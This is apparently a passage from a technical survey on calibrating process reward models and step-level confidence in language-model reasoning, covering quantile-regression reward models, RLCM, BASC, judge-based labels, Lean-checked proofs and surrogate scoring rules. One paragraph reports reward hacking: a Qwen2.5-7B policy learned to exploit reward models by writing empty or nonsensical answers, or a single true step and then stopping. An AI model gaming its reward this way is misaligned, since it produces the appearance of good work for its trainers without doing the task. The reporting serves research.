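A process reward model receives the question and the prefix but not the name of the model that will continue, so it must give the same score whether that model is strong or weak. Park and colleagues tested how well such scores predict prefix success, using eight continuations from each prefix. Their main reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was the best small open reward model on PRMBench at the time. The test problems came from MATH and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder American competition.

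The table gives the ECE for six models before and after the repair that Park and colleagues propose.

| Model that continues | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
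| R1-Llama 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation. It was worst on MATH for the two ordinary Llama models, which come from a different family than the reward model, and on AIME for the two R1 models, which write long reasoning traces. The AIME figures don't fit Park and colleagues' claim that overestimation is worst for weaker models. This may be because the weakest models write visibly poor solutions, which get low scores from the reward model, while the R1 models' wrong solutions look convincing.

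Overestimating the chance of success matters when a system uses that estimate to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the system needs about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts to get at least one right solution with probability C. With C = 0.99, that means two attempts if p is 0.9 and 13 if p is 0.3. A system that mistakes 0.3 for 0.9 would make two attempts and succeed only 51% of the time. Park and colleagues observed this problem with Llama 3.2 1B on MATH. Using the uncorrected scores, the system made about one attempt per question and reached 23% accuracy. Using the corrected scores, it made about 41 attempts and reached 46%, close to the 48% it achieved with the full budget of 64.

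The repair is quantile regression. Park and colleagues gave the reward model three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of prefix success, and trained them on continuations from 500 MATH questions. For quantile β, an output r and a measured success rate z, the loss is

β × max(0, z − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − z)

With β = 0.1, the penalty for overestimating is nine times the penalty for underestimating by the same amount. The best output is then a value that the measured success rate exceeds about 90% of the time, so it is a cautious basis for choosing the number of attempts. The figures in the table use the median.

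Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, apply one curve to all scores, so they can't lower a 0.8 on a hard problem while keeping a 0.8 on an easy one. Retraining can use the content of the question and the position of the step. It did much better than the simpler corrections on AIME, even though its training questions all came from MATH. Llama 3.2 1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a reward model can get a very low ECE by always predicting failure, which makes the ECE of 0.004 for Llama 3.2 1B less impressive.

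Measuring each success rate with only eight continuations also makes the low quantile too low. If every prefix had a success rate of exactly 0.5, the 10% quantile of the measured rates would be 0.25 from sampling noise alone. This error is conservative, but it leads to more attempts than needed. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also predicts quantiles of prefix success, using a method based on optimal transport.

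### Training on the gap between good and bad prefixes

Park and colleagues corrected a separate reward model and left the reasoning model unchanged. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, train the reasoning model itself, so that its hidden states reveal whether it has found the answer yet. They call the method RLCM, for reinforcement learning with confidence margin. It works as follows:

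1. The model writes a trace, and the program cuts it at several lengths.
2. At each cut, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, four times. The share of right answers is Y.
3. A probe, here a small two-layer network, reads the hidden state at the cut and outputs a confidence C. Training adjusts the probe to predict Y with the logarithmic loss. This doesn't change the language model.
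4. The program puts cuts with Y of at least 0.5 in an upper group and the others in a lower group. The margin is the average C of the upper group minus the average C of the lower group, with an empty group counting as zero.
5. The language model's reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times the margin.

Suppose Y is 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 at four cuts, and the probe gives them 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The probe's values average 0.75 in the upper group and 0.35 in the lower group, so the margin is 0.40 and a right answer earns 1.04 in total.

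Y measures whether the model can already answer at the cut, which is not quite the same as prefix success. A sound but unfinished trace may score zero because the model has not yet done the calculation. Y is an even worse measure of whether the steps before the cut are true, since they may all be correct when Y is zero.

The margin also rewards ranking instead of calibration. Adding 0.1 to all four confidences in the example leaves the margin unchanged. It would be largest if the probe gave 1 to both upper cuts and 0 to both lower ones, although the model could answer correctly a quarter of the time at one of the lower cuts. Any calibration must therefore come from the third step, where the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule. The margin encourages traces whose hidden states the probe can tell apart.

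Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and measured the ECE of its confidence in final answers. The averages cover these three mathematics sets and two others.

| Training | Confidence read from | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | Average ECE | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.101 | 54.3% |
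| Correctness only | Probe | 0.108 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 62.1% |
| RLCR | Stated number | 0.243 | 0.321 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 61.0% |
| RLCM | Probe | 0.061 | 0.123 | 0.133 | 0.091 | 61.8% |

RLCM kept nearly all the accuracy gained from ordinary reinforcement learning and had the lowest average ECE, but RLCR was much better calibrated on MATH-500. RLCM's calibration error there was entirely underconfidence, since the model was right 89% of the time while the probe's confidence averaged about 76%.

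The comparison with RLCR is hard to interpret because the RLCR model writes its confidence as a number, while the other confidence scores come from probes. Some of RLCM's advantage may come from the probe, since even the untrained model with a probe had a lower average ECE than RLCR. The probes also differed. Wang and colleagues trained RLCM's probe alongside the model throughout training, but fitted the probes for the untrained and correctness-only models afterwards, on about 10,000 cut points from 80 problems.

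In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues removed these differences by giving four versions the same kind of probe and the same reward weight, and varying only the calibration reward. With a Brier penalty on the final confidence, the ECE on AIME24 was 0.224. Applying the penalty at the intermediate cuts reduced this to 0.064, and replacing the penalty with the margin gave 0.061. On AIME25, the three figures were 0.317, 0.171 and 0.123. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the intermediate cuts. The margin barely helped further on AIME24 and helped more on AIME25, but each set has only 30 problems.

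A better ranking should help most when a system has to choose between several answers, and it did. Weighting each attempt's vote by its confidence raised RLCM's average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. It raised the correctness-only model's accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered RLCR's by 0.8 points.

### Asking for confidence in the reasoning as well

RLCM never asks the model for an opinion of its own reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers after each solution, a confidence c in the answer and a confidence r in the reasoning as a whole. There is no separate number for each step. With their default settings, the reward is

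- for a right answer: 1 − (1 − c)² − 0.4(c − r)²
- for a wrong answer: −c² − 0.15r²

This is RLCR with a term added at the end of each line. The added terms penalize a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

The reward depends on whether the answer is right but not on whether the reasoning is. If a model knows that its answer is right but that one of its supporting dates is wrong, it still earns the most by stating a confidence of 1 in both the answer and the reasoning. The added terms also make the reward slightly improper, so a model that is right half the time does best by reporting about 0.47 for the answer and 0.34 for the reasoning.

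Even so, calibration improved. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an average ECE of 0.18 on mathematics and 0.16 on six sets of other questions, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR. Accuracy was one to two percentage points higher. Discrimination on the other questions did not improve, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.54 for both methods. This suggests that much of the gain comes from lower confidence overall. A test of the two added terms also suggests this, because the penalty for wrong answers alone gave an ECE of 0.15 on the other questions, while the term for right answers alone gave 0.21.

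Lee and Lee tested this explanation by randomly shuffling the trained model's confidences among its answers. If training had only lowered the model's confidence overall, shuffling would not raise the ECE. In mathematics, shuffling raised it only from 0.18 to 0.19. On the other questions, it raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, so there the model had also learned something about which answers were more likely to be correct.

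They also report that confidence in the reasoning was better calibrated. For this result, they had a language model judge whether the reasoning supported the known answer, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Reasoning can also support the right answer with false claims, as in the example with the wrong date for Kurosawa.

### Step labels without continuations

If the right answer is available, a researcher can also measure directly how much a step changes the model's belief in it, with no continuations at all. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compare the probability of the right answer A with that of several wrong answers W, with and without the step s:

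score = log [p(A | q, s) / p(A | q)] − average of log [p(W | q, s) / p(W | q)]

Suppose a step raises the right answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the only wrong answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.15. Each change adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the step's score, for a total of 1.39. A step that changes neither probability scores zero.

Compared with generating eight continuations per step, this reduced labelling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98%. Reward models trained on the two kinds of labels separated good steps from bad ones about equally well on the MATH part of ProcessBench, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.765 and 0.759. The model trained on the faster labels was better at locating the first error, with an average score of 34.6 compared with 27.7. The method depends on including the wrong answers. When Lee and colleagues used only the right answer's probability,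 the area under the curve fell to 0.419, which is worse than guessing.

These scores aren't probabilities of truth. Lee and colleagues turn them into labels between 0 and 1 by subtracting the median score, dividing by the typical distance from the median and applying the function σ. The median step therefore always gets 0.5, even if 95% of the steps are true. A true step that only restates the question also tends to get a middling label, because it doesn't change the probability the model assigns to any answer.

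### Claims that the final answer cannot test

Correcting the false date of 1980 for Kurosawa's first Academy Award wouldn't change the answer to the question. Nearly all continuations would name Kurosawa with either date, so both dates would get a Monte Carlo label close to 1. Checking for revisions wouldn't help, because the model doesn't need to revise the date to reach the right answer. A contrastive score could even be higher for the false date, if that date made the right answer more likely. The same problem affects any claim that the rest of the solution doesn't depend on.

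A sharp fall in prefix success is better evidence that a step is wrong. If prefix success drops from 0.95 before a step to 0.40 after it, with eight continuations on each side, the difference is nearly three standard errors and the step is worth checking. A correct step can also cause such a drop by leading the model into a method that it can't finish. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 is less than one standard error, so eight continuations would often miss it.

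Nobody can compute these labels without a known answer, but a model trained on them can still be applied to new questions. The evidence is fairly encouraging for predictions of success. The reward models that Park and colleagues corrected on MATH had an ECE below 0.1 on AIME. RLCM, trained mainly on mathematics, had an ECE of 0.051 in programming, 0.102 in graduate-level science and 0.145 in logic. However, both groups needed the answers to the new questions to measure this, and neither checked whether the individual claims were true. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular cache is causing a crash may have no known answer to check continuations against.

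## Labelling steps when no answer is known

When nobody knows the final answer, a step's label has to come from something other than the truth, such as a second attempt by the same model or another model's opinion. This substitute label, L, is 1 or 0, like a true label. If training scores a confidence q by the squared error (q − L)², the model minimizes its expected error by reporting the probability that L is 1. This equals the probability that the claim is true only if L is accurate or its errors in the two directions cancel. The sources that can label the most kinds of claim tend to be the least accurate.

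### Agreement with one more attempt

The easiest labels to get come from the model itself. An answer's self-consistency, s, is the probability that the model would give the same answer on another attempt. Estimating s for a single question takes many attempts, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) shows that calibration needs only one extra attempt per question. Let B be 1 if the new attempt agrees with the original answer and 0 otherwise. A single B is a very poor estimate of s, but B is 1 with probability s, so its average over many answers approaches their average self-consistency.

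The BASC method first gives each answer a score, which can be its token probability or the output of a probe trained to predict B. It then uses isotonic regression to fit a rising step function from the scores to B. Suppose that five groups of 100 answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, have agreement rates of 0.55, 0.70, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.95. The third rate is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their average, 0.68. A new answer gets the rate of the group with the nearest score, without a second attempt.

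Zollo and colleagues tested nine models with up to 14 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. They also tested six of these models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over all the combinations of model and question set.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated number | 0.268 | 0.635 |
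| BASC with token probability | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a trained probe | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 further attempts | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Trained probe, calibrated with true labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

BASC reduced the calibration error of token probabilities by about two-thirds without using labels, but it did not improve their discrimination. It was also better calibrated than the agreement rate over 100 attempts, even though that rate is what it is meant to predict. One likely reason is that BASC gives many answers the same confidence, so cases where agreement is too high cancel out cases where it is too low.

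Zollo and colleagues also prove that BASC's confidences become calibrated to self-consistency as the number of calibration questions n grows. The guarantee is very loose, because the bound on the error shrinks only as √(log n)/n^(1/6). If the bound's unknown constant factor were 1, reaching 0.1 would take about ten billion questions. The guarantee also applies only to new questions of the same kind. When the researchers calibrated token probabilities on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on the other, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities.

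The bigger problem, as with any resampling, is repeated mistakes. Suppose 1,000 answers have the same score. The model gets 700 right and 200 wrong, and repeats these 900 answers whenever it tries again. It gets the other 100 wrong and never repeats an answer. The extra attempt agrees 900 times, so BASC assigns a confidence of 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time. More questions or attempts would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

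These experiments concern final answers. To label a step, a program could have the model write it again from the same prefix and compare the two versions, which takes a tenth of the sampling that Gani and colleagues used. But Ni and colleagues found that, in mathematics, variety among resampled steps identified wrong steps barely better than guessing. If agreement hardly separates true steps from false ones, a confidence calibrated to it may be close to the average for nearly every step.

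### Asking a judge sixteen times

A judge model reads a solution it didn't write, so it can miss a mistake by overlooking it, without making the same mistake itself. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter process reward model on the labelled solutions.

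To test the labels, they marked 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without looking at the judge's verdicts. A single check agreed with their marks on 76% of the steps, and the majority vote agreed on 89%. If the judge had a 76% chance of being right on every step, and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. Much of the shortfall probably comes from mistakes the judge repeats across checks, which voting can't remove.

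On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first error in a solution, the reward model scored 67.5 when trained on majority votes, 63.9 when trained on single checks and, surprisingly, only 66.4 when trained on labels from a judge that had seen the right answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biases the judge, which accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. The gap between majority votes and this judge is only 1.1 points, but the explanation fits the Kurosawa example, where the answer is right despite a false date in the reasoning.

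The vote discards information that a calibrated confidence would need. A step that 9 of the 16 checks accept gets the same label as one that all 16 accept. Using the share of accepting votes as the label would preserve this difference, but that share measures how consistently the judge repeats its verdict, so it has the same weakness as any other self-consistency measure. Rahman and colleagues report how well the reward model finds errors and works in training, but not whether its confidence is calibrated.

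### Scoring a whole batch of labels

Gadetsky and colleagues don't ask the judge for a verdict at all. They insert a plus sign after each step that they suppose is correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and then read how probable the language model finds those marks. If the first error is at step j, the score is

score(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks after a step. For the possibility that there is no error, every step gets a plus.

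The method's new feature is scoring many solutions together. The researchers put about 13 marked solutions into one text and average their scores. The marks on earlier solutions are part of the model's input when it assesses later ones, so they act as worked examples. A set of marks scores well if the marks fit the solutions and one another. A process reward model built from the same language model then proposes first-error positions for each batch, and training rewards it for proposals with a high joint score. After training, it assesses each solution separately.

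Worked examples can also bias the model's predictions. If the first dozen solutions contain only plus signs, the model predicts plus signs in the next one too, regardless of its content. The joint score can therefore be very high when every solution has the label "no error", or when every solution has its first error at step 1. To prevent this, Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when more than 75% of the batch has one of these two extreme labels, with longer solutions counting somewhat more. For 13 six-step solutions all labelled "no error", the penalty lowers the average score by about 0.49.

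This correction assumes a certain rate of wrong solutions. That suits the training data, PRM800K, in which most solutions reach a wrong answer. But a model that makes no mistakes in 90% of its solutions would exceed the limit even with accurate labels, and the penalty would then favour marking errors that don't exist.

The method's probabilities also depend on a training setting, γ. To stop the reward model from becoming certain too early, the researchers add γ times the entropy of its predictions to the reward, with γ = 3. If solutions were scored one at a time, the best prediction would give position j a probability proportional to exp(score(j)/γ), so odds of 9 to 1 in the original model would shrink to about 2 to 1. Scoring solutions jointly complicates the calculation, but the entropy term still flattens the probabilities. The researchers chose γ to keep training stable, so the resulting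 probabilities need not match how often steps are correct.

The trained model beat the same language model scoring solutions one at a time by 8.5 to 13.3 points on the four parts of ProcessBench. The often-quoted gain of 15 points is for faulty solutions to olympiad-level problems, where the trained model located the first error in 34% of cases, up from 19%. Its average score over the four parts was 48, well below ScalePRM's 67.5, although ScalePRM had the advantage of a larger judge that wrote out its reasoning.

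The unsupervised reward model did better as a training reward. Gadetsky and colleagues compared it with a reward model trained on human labels for the same solutions, and with rewarding correct final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% accuracy on three mathematics sets when trained with the unsupervised reward, and 43.2% when rewarded for correct final answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward model trained on human labels collapsed within 50 rounds, while the unsupervised one lasted to the end of training.

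The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both reward models. With the one trained on human labels, it began to write empty or nonsensical responses after about 30 rounds. With the unsupervised one, it began to write a single sensible step and stop after about 100 rounds. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it observed that there were two cases and wrote nothing more. Better labels would not have prevented this, since the step was true. Rewarding correct steps encourages safe claims, just as rewarding calibrated ones does.

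### Adjusting a judge with a hundred labels

A few true labels can make a judge's probabilities much more accurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI, from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads a problem and a solution and directly outputs a probability for each of several options, such as "correct" and "incorrect". Because language models tend to favour options in certain positions, the researchers ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the average p with a two-parameter formula known as Platt scaling:

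r = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

The parameter a stretches or compresses the log-odds, as temperature scaling does. Temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct a judge whose probabilities are all too high. The parameter b can, because it shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. The researchers choose a and b to minimize the logarithmic loss on the labelled examples. For final answers in mathematics they found a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turns 0.9 into 0.85 and 0.5 into 0.36.

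They fitted the formula separately for steps, using solutions from ProcessBench, and tested it on other solutions from the same benchmark.

| Judge | Labelled solutions | ECE | Brier score | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model of the same size | 0 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.940 |
| Ordinary Qwen model of the same size | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 100 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
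| FuturixAI's judge | 0 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.972 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |

With 100 labels, all three judges are almost perfectly calibrated, and FuturixAI's judge still leads only in discrimination. Each label covers a whole solution with about five marked steps, so the fit uses nearly 500 step labels, a tiny fraction of the number in PRM800K. This result is close to a best case because the labelled solutions came from the same problem sets and the same models as the test solutions.

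Agnihotri and Kapoor used the judge to reward a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for its final answers, keeping a and b fixed at values they had fitted to answers from four other models. On the full set of training problems, the judge was slightly underconfident. When they trained only on the 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right.

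Changes in the share of right answers can explain why confidence was too high in one case and too low in the other. Of the answers used to fit a and b, 36% were right. If that share drops to 17% and the judge's scores for right answers and for wrong answers keep the same distributions, all the odds should be multiplied by 0.36, so a confidence of 0.5 should become 0.27. On the full training set, the small model was right much more often, so the odds should have gone up. A fit on ordinary steps could fail in the same way on the steps of a very hard problem, although the researchers measured this only for final answers.

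They propose refitting a and b on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but had not yet tried this. In programming, refitting lowered the ECE only from 0.142 to 0.090, perhaps because a judge that reads code without running it can't tell which programs will fail. Labels may not exist for problems that experts can't solve.

Using the judge to provide the reward raised the small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the answer key. On the hard problems alone, the judge did somewhat worse than the key (74.1% compared with 75.3%). The judge was about fifteen times the size of the model it trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a judge can assess the work of a model stronger than itself.

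### Proving the claim

A proof checker can give much stronger evidence than a judge. Usually a language model translates the claim into a formal language such as Lean and writes a proof, and a small program checks every inference. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms and any assumptions written into it, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

A proof is stronger evidence that a claim is true than a failed search for one is that the claim is false, because the prover may have stopped too early. A fair procedure would try to prove both the claim and its negation, and leave the claim unlabelled if both attempts fail. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true, and that the prover proves 70 of them but refutes only 10 of the 20 false ones. Then 87.5% of the labelled claims are true, compared with 80% of all the claims. A model trained on those labels would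 learn to be overconfident about the unlabelled claims. If the prover refuted no claims, every label would be "true", and the model would learn to give every claim a confidence of 1.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use Lean to train models without an answer key. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the most common answer goes to Lean. If the proof succeeds, attempts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If it fails, attempts with the most common answer get a reward near zero, and the others get higher rewards the more common their answer is among the remaining attempts. For example, if five attempts give one answer, two give a second and one gives a third, the rewards per attempt are −0.002, 0.108 and −0.204 respectively. These rewards let training continue, but they are not labels, because nothing shows that the second answer is right.

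The results depend on what the scheme does when no proof is found. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B reached 35.4% with this scheme, close to the 35.6% from training with known answers. Giving no reward after a failed proof lowered the average to 33.5%. Rewarding the most common answer after a failed proof lowered it to 28.3%, which was worse than the 32.6% from rewarding the most common answer every time without any proofs. This is probably because answers that Lean can't confirm are wrong more often than the rest, so agreement is least reliable in the cases where this variant relies on it.

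JURY-RL checks only final answers, but formal proofs could label steps in the same way. The amount of mathematics that models can translate is growing very fast. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Lean has checked each of the proof's 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### Mistranslated claims

A checked proof shows that the formal statement is true, but that statement may not mean the same thing as the original step. In Chen and colleagues' training set, 15.5% of the answers that passed the Lean check were wrong, compared with 24% of those that an ordinary language-model judge accepted. But the Lean check rejected 12% of the right answers, while the judge rejected only 4%. The researchers attribute the Lean system's mistakes to the stages before the proof check, including translation. Scoring can allow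 for such error rates once someone has measured them against true labels.

Small details in the translation to Lean can change whether a statement is true. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 7 + 7 equals 7 if the translator declares the numbers as natural and 3 if it declares them as integers. A translated statement can also be too easy to prove. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a mistake in the definitions that people had to take on trust, which weakened a theorem without making its proof invalid. Succinct recommends writing those definitions by hand and using the model only for proofs.

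The natural way to formalize a step in a reasoning trace is to assume everything before it, but an earlier mistake can then make every later step provable. In the fraction problem, the question gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and step 3 miscopies the 2/5 as 3/5. The two equations contradict each other, so Lean can prove anything from them, including x = 5 and x = 1,000. Every step after the mistake would be labelled "valid". The translator should therefore assume only the premises that the step uses, and the prover should check whether those premises contradict each other.

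Working with software can avoid some of this translation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs the tests had missed.

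The meaning of "no crash" is clear, and the tests had already fixed which parts of each library to check. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 specified starting points in a modelled processor and operating system. They don't show that a whole library can't crash, and a program that gives a wrong answer without crashing would pass.

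### Claims with no formal version

Many steps can't be formalized. Lean can prove that 1951 is earlier than 1994, but not that Kurosawa won an Academy Award in 1951, which depends on historical records. An engineer's model might prove that a function never reads outside its memory, but it can't formally prove that a particular cache caused last night's crash, because that depends on what happened on a real machine. To prove that a change won't affect other users, someone would first have to write down everything those users rely on.

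Formal labels come mostly from algebra, logic and code, and these may be the steps where models make the fewest mistakes. Suppose a trace contains 80 algebra claims, which the model gets right 99% of the time, and 20 interpretations of the question, which it gets right 70% of the time. If the model gives every claim a confidence of 0.99, it is perfectly calibrated on the formally labelled algebra but overconfident by 29 percentage points on the interpretations. A single mistaken interpretation can make all the correct algebra after it irrelevant.

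## Correcting the score when the substitute label is sometimes wrong

Claims that nobody can formalize have to get their labels from a judge or a vote, and some of those labels will be wrong. Suppose that a label misses 10% of true claims and passes 30% of false ones. A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.9 then expects the label to be "true" with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

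Under a proper scoring rule, a model that believes a claim with probability p gets its best expected score by reporting 0.3 + 0.6p. If its belief is 0.9, its best report is 0.84. Its best report is 0.3 when it is certain the claim is false and 0.9 when it is certain the claim is true. The best report matches the belief only at 0.75, where the two kinds of label error cancel. More training data would only bring the model's reports closer to these distorted values.

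If the two error rates are known, we can undo the distortion afterwards by converting each report q to (q − 0.3)/0.6. But this also magnifies any error in the report, and it can produce invalid probabilities: a report of 0.95 becomes 1.08. The alternative is to correct the score itself, so that the model learns to report the right probability directly.

### Cancelling the errors

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, replace the usual scores with two new ones whose average equals the score that the truth would have given. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the proper scores of a report q for a true and a false claim. Let e₁ be the share of true claims that the label misses, and e₀ the share of false claims that it passes. The new scores, R(q, 1) for the label "true" and R(q, 0) for the label "false", must satisfy one equation for true claims and one for false claims:

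(1 − e₁)R(q, 1) + e₁R(q, 0) = S(q, 1)

e₀R(q, 1) + (1 − e₀)R(q, 0) = S(q, 0)

Solving them gives the surrogate scoring rule:

R(q, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Take the Brier score in the form where higher is better, one minus the squared error. A report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.19 if it is false. With e₁ = 0.1 and e₀ = 0.3, the corrected scores are

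R(0.9, 1) = (0.7 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.19)/0.6 = 1.123

R(0.9, 0) = (0.9 × 0.19 − 0.3 × 0.99)/0.6 = −0.21

If the claim is true, the label is "true" 90% of the time, and the average score is 0.9 × 1.123 − 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.99. If the claim is false, the average is 0.3 × 1.123 − 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.19. Both match the scores from grading against the truth, so a model whose confidence is 0.9 again gets the highest average score by reporting 0.9.

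The formula fails when e₁ + e₀ = 1, because the label then marks true and false claims as true equally often and carries no information. The proof also requires the label's errors to be independent of the model's beliefs, both among true claims and among false ones.

Liu and colleagues took the formula from earlier work on training classifiers with noisy labels. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to rewards for correct answers in reinforcement learning. They estimated from data how often a reward model accepted wrong answers and how often it rejected right ones. Correcting for these errors raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. They did not train stated confidence, so their result supports using the correction to improve answers but is not evidence about calibration.

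### The cost of a weak label

The corrected score is right on average but noisier. If m is the probability that the label is "true", its variance is

m(1 − m) × [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]² / (1 − e₁ − e₀)²

(Liu and colleagues print an extra factor of 2, apparently by mistake, since a score with two possible values has exactly the variance above.) The denominator shrinks toward zero as the label's accuracy approaches chance. The table shows the effect for a model whose actual and reported confidence are both 0.9, using a label with the same error rate for true and false claims. The last column gives the number of claims needed for an equally precise average score, relative to the number needed with true labels.

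| Error rate | Score if the label is "true" | Score if the label is "false" | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 1.26 | −0.08 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 1.59 | −0.41 | 16 |
| 40% | 2.59 | −1.41 | 68 |
| 45% | 4.59 | −3.41 | 276 |

If errors are equally common in both directions, using ScalePRM's majority votes, which agree with people 89% of the time, would take about 2.8 times as many claims as using true labels. Using its single checks, which agree 76% of the time, would take 8.5 times as many. That is practical when a program produces the labels. Using Monte Carlo labels that match human ones on only 64% of steps would take 34 times as many.

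### Estimating the error rates from agreement

The correction requires the error rates, and measuring them directly takes true labels. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate them from three or more reporters who judge the same claims. If a reporter gives a probability such as 0.8, the method first turns it into a vote by drawing "true" with probability 0.8. It then counts how often one randomly chosen reporter votes "true", how often two both do, and how often three all do. If π is the share of claims that are true, these frequencies should be

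- one vote: π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀
- two votes: π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²
- three votes: π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³

There are three equations and three unknowns. If the observed frequencies are 0.72, 0.594 and 0.5184, the equations have exactly two solutions. In one, 70% of the claims are true, and the reporters accept 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. In the other, 30% of the claims are true, and the reporters accept 30% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Both fit the votes equally well, so choosing between them requires knowing whether more than half of the claims are true. Counting agreement among four or more reporters adds no information.

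To score one reporter, the method uses a random other reporter's vote as the label and estimates the error rates without the scored reporter's votes. Nobody can then improve their own score by influencing the correction. The guarantee of honesty rests on four assumptions:

- *The claims are similar and independent.* The reporters' error rates are the same for every claim, and the result for one claim doesn't affect another. Some claims may be likelier to be true than others.
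- *The reporters' errors are independent given the truth.* Among false claims, one reporter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and the same holds among true claims.
- *Each reporter uses one strategy throughout.* They may exaggerate or even lie, but they must do it in the same way for every claim.
- *Somebody knows whether most claims are true*, and the share isn't exactly half.

Rates estimated from finite data are imperfect, and the proven bound on the resulting error in the score is loose. In the example above, the score could be off by up to 370 times the error in the estimated rates. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

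### Fourteen sets of human forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets of human judgments with known outcomes. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and three from a 2018 competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The other seven came from experiments at MIT on subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. Each dataset had 50 to 122 questions and 20 to about 3,000 people.

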